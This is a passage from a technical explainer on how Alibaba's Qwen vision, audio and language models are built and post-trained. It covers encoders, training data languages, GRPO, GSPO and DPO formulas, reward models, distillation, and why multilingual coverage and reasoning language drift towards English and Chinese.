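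The language model receives the question and the 768 visual tokens as one sequence and predicts its answer token by token, as it would for text. It does not have to transcribe the sign first, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it read the sign. A model that recognises a no-parking symbol can answer correctly without understanding any Thai.

### Attaching vision to a finished model

Qwen3-VL starts from a language model that has already learned from text. The Qwen team trained the combined model in four stages:

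| Stage | What changes | Tokens | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | merger only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal pretraining | everything | about 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Long context | everything | about 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Very long context | everything | 100 billion | 262,144 |

An untrained merger passes noise to the language model. If the team trained everything at once, the language model would start adjusting to that noise and could lose some of what it knew. The first stage avoids this by freezing the encoder and the language model while the merger learns from captions, pictures of well-known things and images of text. The main attraction of the design is that it needs relatively little training. All four stages together use about 2.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3's text pretraining.

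From the second stage on, the team mixed in plain text to preserve the model's language ability. It also weighted each example by the square root of its length, so a 10,000-token document counts 10 times as much as a 100-token caption. Averaging the error within each example would give the two equal weight, while counting every token equally would give the document 100 times the weight. The team credits the square-root rule with improving results on images without hurting results on text, but its published ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component) cover only the encoder and DeepStack.

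Shanghai AI Laboratory appears to have used a similar design with a much larger encoder. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 241 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. Both figures are six billion higher than those of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-235B-A22B, as would be expected if the lab had attached a six-billion-parameter encoder to that model. Despite its smaller encoder, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scores 0.8 to 10.7 points higher on all nine image and video tests for which the two Qwen reports give results for both models. Alibaba published both sets of scores, and the models also differ in training data and post-training, so the comparison is not a reliable test of encoder size.

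### The languages of the image data

Most of the image data with a known language is Chinese or English. The table summarises the main material for Qwen3-VL:

| Material | Amount and source | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | web images with rewritten captions | mostly Chinese and English |
| Pages mixing text and images | recent websites; books | Chinese and English for websites; not stated for books |
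| Images of text | 30 million collected in-house | not stated |
| Multilingual images of text | about 30 million synthetic, over 1 million real | part of an expansion to 39 languages besides Chinese and English |
| Documents | 3 million PDFs from Common Crawl, 4 million internal | not stated |
| School and university exercises | over 60 million | translated between Chinese and English |
| Video | films, instructional video, first-person recordings and more | not stated |

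Synthetic images of text are the easiest way to add a language, because software can draw any sentence in any available font and the correct transcription is known in advance. Synthetic images outnumber real ones by about 30 to 1 in the multilingual set, so the training data contains far fewer faded shop signs and handwritten menus than clean printed words. The previous model, Qwen2.5-VL, could read only 10 languages besides Chinese and English.

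The Qwen team also trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite image captions for Qwen3-VL's training data, using each image and its original text. Web captions are often useless ("IMG_2041"), and rewriting them adds a lot of detail. But the new caption can contain only what the older model recognized and could describe. If that model cannot read Thai, it may describe the photograph from Bangkok as "a street sign with Thai writing". Qwen3-VL would then learn to label such signs as "Thai writing" but not to read them.

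The next step, removing duplicates, could make this worse because the team compared only the rewritten captions. If photographs of two different Thai signs had the same vague caption, the filter would treat them as duplicates and might keep only one. The team also added more images of kinds that were rare in the collection, which may have made up for some of the loss. The team does not report the effect on any language.

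A similar bias affects pictures of animals, food, landmarks and other named things. The team sampled prominent things more heavily than rarer ones, so the model has enough examples to learn the common things well, but probably few of a dish known mainly in northern Thailand. Specialised text-reading models and Qwen2.5-VL labelled all the in-house images of text, without human annotators. Where those models regularly misread a letter, Qwen3-VL trained on the misreading as if it were correct.

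### Training on images from the start

*More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pretraining as training a single model from scratch on mixed text and images. The model predicts only text, but the sequence includes images, so the same parameters learn about both throughout training. Developers hope this connects the two kinds of knowledge better than adding vision late.

Alibaba switched to joint training for Qwen3.5. It says it trained the model on trillions of "vision-language tokens" but gives no exact total. On the model's Hugging Face page, Alibaba calls the method early fusion and claims that the model matches Qwen3 on text and beats Qwen3-VL on images, reasoning and code. Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder, so it processes the Thai photograph in much the same way as before. But its language model learned to use images while it was still learning language.

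The published scores support the claim about images. Qwen3.5-4B scores 77.6 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, against 76.0 for the older and much larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. It also leads by 92.6 to 72.5 on VlmsAreBlind, which tests simple perception such as whether lines cross. It does slightly worse on CC-OCR, a mixed text-reading test, and much worse on SimpleVQA, which asks for facts about what an image shows (43.4 against 54.3). A small model can store fewer facts, even if its visual perception is good. These comparisons can't separate the effect of joint training from Qwen3.5's other changes.

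*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison, but of a purer form of early fusion, in which image patches go straight into the language model without a separate encoder. These models beat models with an encoder both at the same total number of parameters and at the same amount of computation. The lead shrank as the language model grew from 250 million to 3 billion parameters while the encoder stayed at 300 million. When both designs started from pretrained networks, early fusion needed more training to match the models with an encoder.

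That last result helps explain why Alibaba attached vision to Qwen3, which it had already trained. Joint training makes more sense for a lab that is about to train a new model. The study supports Qwen3.5's design only indirectly, because Qwen3.5 keeps its encoder, and its largest version has 397 billion parameters, far more than any model in the comparison.

### One part writes and another speaks

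Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025, adds sound to text, images and video. The Qwen team divided it into a Thinker, which takes in all the media and writes the answer as text, and a Talker, which says it aloud. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the Talker is a tenth the size.

If the visitor in Bangkok asks about the sign aloud, the system works as follows:

1. Software turns the recording into a chart of how strong each pitch is over time.
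2. The audio encoder compresses the chart into one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so a question of four seconds becomes 50 vectors.
3. The Thinker receives these vectors together with those of the photograph, and begins to write its answer.
4. The Talker reads the text as it appears and predicts a series of sound codes.
5. A small network turns the codes into a sound wave.

Several codes describe each 80 milliseconds of speech. The first gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error. The Talker predicts the first code, and a module with 80 million parameters predicts the rest. Every step uses only what came before, so playback can begin while the Thinker is still generating text. The theoretical delay before the first sound is 234 milliseconds.

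The Talker gets the words of the answer but not the Thinker's internal vectors for them, so a developer can change the text before anyone hears it, for instance with a search result or a safety filter. The Talker also gets the vectors for sound and images, which carry information that the words lack, such as the speaker's tone of voice.

The audio encoder's training data is weighted towards Chinese and English even more than the image data is. Of its 20 million hours, 80% was Chinese and English speech that another model had transcribed. Speech recognition data in other languages made up 10%, and data for general audio understanding made up the remaining 10%.

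The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a better balance of languages in the training audio, which the team doubled to 40 million hours while raising the share of languages other than Chinese and English to 30%. An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-ASR, produced the paired text, so its mistakes in languages it handles less well could pass to the new encoder, just as caption errors do. Each vector now covers 160 milliseconds of audio instead of 80, so ten hours takes 225,000 tokens, which fits in the model's new window of about 262,000.

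Qwen3.5-Omni also fixes a problem with timing. Text and speech tokens arrive at different rates, and the ratio varies with a language's fertility. Qwen3-Omni handled text and speech in two parallel tracks. When they drifted apart, the Talker could skip words, mispronounce them or garble numbers. The new method, called ARIA, puts both kinds of token in one sequence and applies a simple rule at every point:

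speech tokens so far / text tokens so far ≤ all speech tokens / all text tokens

If a sentence has 20 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, the sequence may contain at most 15 speech tokens after the first 5 text tokens, so the speech cannot get ahead of the text. Each sentence has its own ratio of speech to text tokens, so the rule adapts to languages with high fertility (many tokens per word) without a separate setting for each one.

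The Qwen team found that the model answered spoken questions clearly worse than the same questions in writing. The team therefore trained it to answer each spoken question with the answer it had given to the written version. This can make its answers to speech as good as its answers to text in the same language, but it can't correct written answers that were poor to begin with.

Alibaba also calls Qwen3.5-Omni natively multimodal, but uses the term more loosely. The team started with the finished Qwen3.5 language model and kept it frozen while training the audio and vision encoders to work with it. They then trained all the parts together on about 4 trillion tokens. Qwen3.5's own pretraining had included images, but the team added audio afterwards.

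Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash followed in September 2026 with a context window of a million tokens. Its average score over 30 evaluations is more than 26% higher than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's, according to Alibaba's figures in TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026). Alibaba highlights gains in long inputs, coding, real-time use and agents that work with audio and video. The announcement does not mention new languages or changes to the Thinker and Talker.

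### What happens to text in other languages

Adding images and sound could damage a model's text ability, and smaller languages seem most at risk because little of the new data is in them. The best evidence comes from the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, which compares three models of equal size: one pretrained on text, one with images, and one with images and sound. The Qwen team used the same text and image data and matched the amount of training in each medium.

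On 13 text benchmarks, the model with sound and images scored higher than the text-only model on seven, lower on five and the same on one. It scored 79.93 against the text-only model's 78.75 on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, and 64.73 against 65.17 on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries. Differences this small could easily be chance. The team concludes that mixing media early in training neither harms language ability nor measurably improves it. Text does help the model with images and sound.

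The results for the released models look less even. This table shows the multilingual scores of multimodal models minus those of Alibaba's updated July 2025 text-only models of the same size. MMLU-ProX is a knowledge exam, MultiIF tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns, and PolyMATH contains maths problems.

| Model | INCLUDE | MMLU-ProX | MultiIF | PolyMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
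| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, instruct | +0.5 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, thinking | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, instruct | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.8 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, thinking | +0.1 | −0.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, instruct | – | – | −3.9 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, thinking | – | – | −3.5 | −5.5 |

Seventeen of the 20 differences are negative. Most are small, and the losses are often similar in English. The largest instruct model lost 1.6 points on MMLU-ProX and 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, the English exam it is based on. Maths is an exception. The same model gained 4.4 points on AIME, an American maths competition, but lost 5.1 on PolyMATH. Qwen3-Omni's instruct model gained 3.7 on AIME and lost 5.2 on PolyMATH. Better mathematical reasoning in English evidently did not carry over to the other languages.

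In the tables of the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the largest model's instruct version beats the July 2025 text model on 5 of 17 language benchmarks, and its thinking version does so on 3 of 22. This conflicts with the report's claim that the largest model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. The claim does hold for some smaller models compared with the original Qwen3 releases.

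Pretraining caused almost no loss in the controlled experiment, so the differences may come from post-training. They may also reflect how well Alibaba had tuned its newer text models. A small average loss could hide a severe loss in two or three small languages.

There is even less evidence for the newer models. Measuring any loss in text performance from joint training in Qwen3.5 would require a text-only model trained on the same text. Alibaba compares Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with its text-and-image counterpart on 14 text benchmarks. The Omni model scores lower on 12, usually by less than three points, but none of the 14 is a multilingual test.

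### Fewer languages in speech than in text

Coverage shrinks at each step from reading text to speaking. A dash means that there is no known count.

| Release | Text | Text read from images | Speech understood | Speech produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29 in Qwen2.5 | 10, plus Chinese and English | none | none |
| Qwen3-VL | 119 in Qwen3 | 39, apparently plus Chinese and English | none | none |
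| Qwen3-Omni | 119 | – | 19 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 | 201 | – | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 201 | – | 74, plus 39 Chinese dialects | 29, plus 7 Chinese dialects |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | – | – | – | – |

The text figures include dialects. For speech, Alibaba lists 113 languages and dialects for input and 36 for generation in Qwen3.5-Omni, but these totals count many varieties of Chinese separately, and Cantonese appears as both a language and a dialect. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives only 10 languages for speech generation in its opening summary, but that is the figure for Qwen3-Omni, so the detailed list of 36 is more likely to be right.

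The model handles 74 spoken languages, but the report says only that the multilingual part of the encoder's training data covers "more than 20 languages". If the number is not far above 20, the model must have learned most of the others from audio in later stages, or through their similarity to languages it had already been trained on.

Speech with accurate transcripts is harder to collect than text, and training a model to speak also requires clean recordings. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to whether a model supports it. Qwen3.5-Omni can speak Icelandic, which has under half a million speakers, but not Bengali, which has over 200 million. It understands spoken Bengali, Swahili and Lingala but cannot answer aloud in them, and Hausa and Yoruba are not listed for speech input or output. Qwen3-Omni could understand Thai speech but not produce it, while Qwen3.5-Omni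 can do both.

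## Post-training: demonstrations, preferences and rewards

The Qwen team put its two strongest Qwen3 models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, through four stages of post-training, then used them to train the six smaller ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes each stage in some detail but gives little information about the languages of the training data.

### Stage 1: examples of long reasoning

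The first stage gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The method is supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on example answers. For a question x and an example answer y, training reduces

loss = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to token y_t, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss falls as the model finds each token of the example less surprising.

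The examples cover mathematics, code, logic and science, and each problem has a verified answer or software tests. The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove problems whose answers were hard to check and problems it could already solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive, apparently guessed or written in an unsuitable mixture of languages. It kept this stage short because the aim was to establish the habit of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

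The filter removes examples that mix languages but does not add any in Thai or Hausa. The team does not state which languages the problems were in. For comparison, *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 43,218 reasoning examples in six languages, about 7,000 in each.

### Stage 2: reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The Qwen team chose 3,995 problems that the model had not seen in the first stage and that were as hard as possible but still within its reach. Each came with a verifier, a program or rule that checks the answer.

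The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes G answers, y_1 to y_G.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r_i, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Software turns each reward into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards.
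4. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely, and those of answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the model is asked how many positive divisors 72 has, and its four answers are 12, 10, 8 and 6. Only 12 is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four were correct, each correct answer would get an advantage of only 1, so correct answers count for more when they are rarer. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

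The model usually goes through several small updates on one batch of answers, so it gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. GRPO limits this movement. In the notation of Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, slightly simplified, training maximises

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

averaged over all problems. Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρ_i,t is the current probability of token t in that answer divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearest limit.

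If ε = 0.2 and the probability of a token in the correct answer has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. This is above the limit of 1.2, so the formula uses 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Making the token more likely would not increase J, so training stops raising its probability. For a token in a wrong answer, training stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8.

This stage raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. The test has 30 questions, so the model answered about four and a half more correctly, averaged over 64 attempts at each question.

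A mathematical verifier works in any language because it only checks the final number. But a model learns from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. If it always fails the Yoruba version of a problem, its four attempts all receive zero reward and there is no advantage to learn from, even if it often solves the English version. The Qwen team does not state which languages its 3,995 problems were in.

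Training in one language can still help others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) evaluates Qwen3-8B-Base on very difficult reasoning tasks that it had not seen in training. Training on English problems raised its score in all 14 languages tested, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The gain was 2.0 points in Thai, 1.7 in English and 0.8 in Swahili. Training on Thai problems raised the average by 2.6 points under one of the two reward schemes but by only 0.7 under the other, so English was not necessarily the best language to train in.

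### Why Qwen replaced GRPO

GRPO became unstable in long training runs, especially with mixture-of-experts models. After an update, such a model may send the same token to different experts, so the token's probability can jump even though the answer as a whole has barely changed. The Qwen team first dealt with this by recording which experts the old model had used and forcing the new model to use them when calculating the ratios between new and old token probabilities. This required extra memory and communication between processors.

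Qwen then introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in July 2025. It keeps GRPO's advantage but uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s_i = ( π_new(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|)

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities of the full answer under the current model and the one that wrote it. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an answer has four tokens with ratios of 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, their product is 1.17 and s_i is 1.04. One unstable token therefore has little influence. The objective is

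J = (1/G) Σ_i min( s_i A_i , clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

so clipping now affects an entire answer or none of it. In a test on a model built from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned more from the same amount of training. It also no longer needed the recorded experts. The team used it for the updated Qwen3 models released that summer.

GSPO's success may come mostly from clipping whole answers, rather than from weighting them by the whole-answer ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that kept the clipping but removed the ratio as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped.

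Qwen3-VL uses a third method, Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO). SAPO reduces a token's influence smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1, rather than cutting it off at a fixed limit. The model can therefore still learn from the rest of an answer that contains a few unusual tokens. The influence fades faster for tokens in bad answers because, as Gao and colleagues explain, making one token less likely makes many others in the vocabulary more likely, and most of those are also unsuitable.

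### Stage 3: two modes in one model

After reinforcement learning, the model could reason at length but also needed to give quick answers, so the Qwen team fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The team generated the reasoning examples with the model from the second stage and kept the good ones. A marker in the user's message turns reasoning on or off, and the model follows the latest marker in a conversation.

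When the model reaches the user's limit on thinking tokens, software inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The model's ability to do this appeared once it had learned both modes, without separate training. Because the limit is in tokens, the same budget allows less reasoning in a language that needs more tokens per word, such as Greek.

This is the only one of the four stages where the team describes a measure aimed at low-resource languages. The examples without reasoning included multilingual tasks, and the team raised the share of translation tasks. It does not give the new share or list the languages. Translation is a sensible choice because existing sentence pairs provide a correct answer in the target language, but it mainly teaches the model to express a given meaning in another language. A model can translate a paragraph into Hausa and still be poor at answering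 a question in Hausa, which also requires deciding what to say and how formally to say it.

### Stage 4: general reinforcement learning

The last stage covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The team wanted to improve five kinds of ability: following instructions, following formats, matching human preferences, using tools as an agent, and handling specialised situations such as answering from retrieved documents.

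Safety is not among the five. The team describes no training in when to refuse, in English or any other language, though the human preference data may have included examples of good refusals. By contrast, Alibaba announced safeguards against dangerous uses when it launched Qwen4-Max, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters*.

The rewards came from three sources. Rules checked things like format and length. For questions with a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the model's response against it. For open-ended questions without one, the team trained a reward model on human preferences.

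The table shows how Qwen3-32B's scores changed in thinking mode. Arena-Hard tests general helpfulness, IFEval tests instruction following in English, and Multi-IF tests it in eight languages. CounterFactQA is an in-house test of whether the model detects false premises.

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
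| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The last two stages made the model a better assistant but slightly worse at mathematics and programming, which the team accepted. Only one of the 13 tests in this comparison, Multi-IF, is multilingual. It covers English, Spanish, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Chinese, so it cannot show whether the extra translation helped any low-resource language.

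### How a reward model learns from preferences

To collect preferences, a developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If y_w is the preferred answer to question x and y_l is the rejected one, the probability that a person prefers y_w is

P = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

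where r is the score that the reward model gives. Training minimises −log P over all the comparisons. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference matters, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the same pairs, with the loss

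−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy made before training, and β controls how close the model stays to that copy. The loss falls when, relative to the copy, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. With β = 0.1, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowering the rejected answer's by 5 gives σ(1) = 0.73, the same as in the Bradley-Terry example.

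The Qwen team does not state the languages in which it collected preferences for Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, however, the team built multilingual preference pairs from human judgements and used DPO to train the Talker, the part of Qwen3.5-Omni that produces speech. This shows that Alibaba can collect such data, but the pairs concern how an answer sounds rather than its content.

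### Why a reward model may misjudge other languages

A reward model is usually a language model with an added part that outputs a score, so it inherits the language model's weaknesses. If it is weak in Yoruba, it can't distinguish a correct Yoruba answer from a fluent wrong one. A reward model trained mostly on English preferences may also learn signs of quality that hold mainly in English, such as a certain length or a friendly, informal tone. In Korean or Japanese, the right verb ending depends on the relationship between the speakers, and English comparisons contain no examples of choosing the wrong one.

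GRPO and GSPO cancel out some of the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model gives every Hindi answer two points less than an equally good English one. Both methods subtract the mean reward of the answers to the same question, which removes the two-point difference if all the answers are in Hindi. If the reward model ranks the Hindi answers wrongly, it does more damage, because training then makes the worse ones more likely.

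Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. If the reward model can't distinguish between four Yoruba answers and scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which are as large as those from a real difference in quality.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that works from reference answers, has a related limitation because it officially supports 90 fewer languages than Qwen3. In those languages, a reference answer helps if the judge only has to match a number or a name, but is less useful for judging an essay.

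M-RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers in 23 languages. The models did clearly worse outside English, sometimes changed their preference when the language changed, and did better in languages with more training data. They also did better when the test was better translated, so part of the gap comes from the test itself. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu tested five language models as judges in 25 languages. Average agreement between verdicts on the same material in different languages was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

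### Evidence that preferences transfer

Preference training in one language can improve a model in others. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language, then used them to train language models to write summaries and hold open-ended conversations in another. In some settings, human judges preferred the resulting model to the same model without this training in more than 70% of comparisons. A reward model from a different language occasionally worked better than one from the same language.

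Hong, Lee and colleagues found in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) that English reward models beat those trained in the target language by an average of 3–4% on tests in that language.

These results are compatible with M-RewardBench, because an English reward model can do worse in Korean than in English and still be the best one available for Korean. Much of what people want from an answer, such as relevance, completeness and a clear structure, hardly depends on the language. Transfer should be weakest where local usage matters, as with levels of politeness, and where the model is very weak in the language.

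Qwen3's scores are consistent with this. In the fourth stage, general reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B gained 8.4 points on Multi-IF and 6.6 on the English IFEval in thinking mode. Without thinking, the gains were 5.5 and 4.8. The training evidently helped outside English too, but some of it may have been in Multi-IF's seven non-English languages, so this is not a clean test of transfer.

It therefore makes sense for a developer adapting Qwen to a new language to start with an existing English or multilingual reward model. The developer could then collect a few hundred comparisons from native speakers to measure how often the model's preferences match theirs, and decide whether a larger set is worth the cost.

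### Rewards for describing what is in the picture

Vision-language models often mention things that are not in the picture. A model describing a photograph of a kitchen may add a kettle because kitchens usually have one. Rewards can make this worse if the judge gives higher scores to detailed answers without checking them against the image, since the added kettle then raises the score.

In *RLHF-V* (2023), Tianyu Yu, Yuan Yao and colleagues had people correct the wrong parts of a model's descriptions. Comparing the original with the correction shows exactly which words were wrong, which an overall preference between two long descriptions doesn't. Training on 1,400 of these corrections cut the rate of invented content by 34.8%.

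According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen team filtered Qwen3-VL's example answers with reward models based on Qwen2.5-VL, checking especially whether the answers interpreted the image correctly. The team also removed mathematics problems that a text-only Qwen3 model could solve without the picture, so the remaining problems require it. During general reinforcement learning, the team rewarded open-ended answers for factual accuracy as well as helpfulness and style.

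The team also trained the model on tasks where its prior knowledge misleads it, such as counting objects in unusual pictures and reading clocks. A model that has learned that dogs have four legs may answer "four" for a drawing of a dog with five. Because the correct count is known, the reward can penalise this wrong answer. It is unclear how much each of these measures reduced invented details.

To judge answers in languages other than Chinese and English, a model needs to understand both the picture and the language of the answer. The team used Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct and Qwen3 as judges and gave them a reference answer. Qwen2.5-VL can read signs in only a dozen languages, so it has to rely on the reference for the rest. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 1.2 million examples, mostly in Chinese and English.

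### Distillation into the smaller models

The Qwen team used distillation for the six smaller Qwen3 models, which range from 600 million to 30 billion parameters, because putting every model through all four stages would take a lot of compute. First, each small model, or student, learned from answers that teacher models had written with and without thinking. Then the student wrote its own answers, and the team compared the student's probabilities at every token with those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

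Training in this second phase reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. One common form is

D = Σ_v p_S(v) log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to v as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when they agree completely. The student gets detailed feedback at every token, while GRPO gives it only one reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

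The team compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, starting from the same model after the first phase:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Plus learning from the teacher's probabilities | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time, though it requires an already trained teacher model. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. The comparison used only mathematics and programming problems, so it does not show how well distillation works for other languages.

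Instruction-following seems to pass to a student model more easily than knowledge. In thinking mode, Qwen3-14B scores 74.8 on Multi-IF, higher than either teacher, but its 71.7 on the INCLUDE exam questions is below the teachers' 73.7 and 78.7. The smallest model's INCLUDE score rose only from 34.3 before post-training to 35.9 after it. A student is also unlikely to learn good Hausa from a teacher that writes it badly.

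Some researchers have tried replacing the stronger teacher with a copy of the same model that is given extra information, such as a correct solution, and training the original to imitate the copy. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on programming problems the models had not trained on. The method lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.5 points and Qwen3-14B's by 0.5, while GRPO raised them by 3.7 and 4.9. The method had looked better in earlier work because that evaluation reused the training problems.

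### What later Qwen models changed

Alibaba still combines examples, distillation and reinforcement learning, but has changed the problems it trains its models on. It trained Qwen3-VL on about 30,000 problems with checkable answers, over seven times as many as Qwen3, though the newer set also includes image problems. The team discarded problems that a preliminary model failed in all 16 attempts, and those that the model in training solved more than 90% of the time, because both kinds provide little or no training signal for GRPO-like methods. Distillation used only text, but the team found that it also improved reasoning about images.

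Qwen3-Omni learned from the same two Qwen3 teachers, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team trained specialist teachers for areas such as programming, vision and audio, then combined their abilities in one student. A final round of reinforcement learning used long conversations to correct problems that single questions rarely reveal, including changes of persona and unintended switches of language. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5-Omni thus both have rewards that discourage answering in the wrong language. These rewards target the problem more directly than the filter in Qwen3's first stage.

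The newer models are trained more on agentic tasks. Qwen describes reinforcement learning for Qwen3.5 "across million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba varied the task length, file complexity and set of tools when training Qwen3.8-Max. One reward system ran the model's code, judged its text and images against written criteria, and used other agents to inspect the results. Software balanced the mix of tasks, difficulty and tools within each training batch. The description doesn't mention balancing languages, so a batch could still be almost entirely in English and Chinese.

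## Which language the model reasons in

A model asked a question in Thai may reason for several pages in English or Chinese before answering in Thai. Asking it to reason in Thai often doesn't change this. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. On competition mathematics in 11 languages, the model reasoned in the requested language only 46% of the time. It nearly always did so for Russian, but it reasoned in English when asked for French and mostly in Chinese when asked for Japanese.

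The language a model reasons in affects accuracy, because most models reason best in English, and cost, because tokenizers split words in some languages into more tokens. It also determines who can check the reasoning for mistakes, which a Thai nurse who asks about a dose can't do if it's in a language she doesn't read.

### Why rewarding only the answer favours English

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, can push a model towards English even if the reward doesn't favour English. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a Thai problem, four with English reasoning and four with Thai. Three of the English answers and one of the Thai answers are correct. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2 for the English answers and 1 − 3 = −2 for the Thai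 ones, so training makes English reasoning more likely. The next batch contains fewer Thai attempts, so the model gets less practice at reasoning in Thai.

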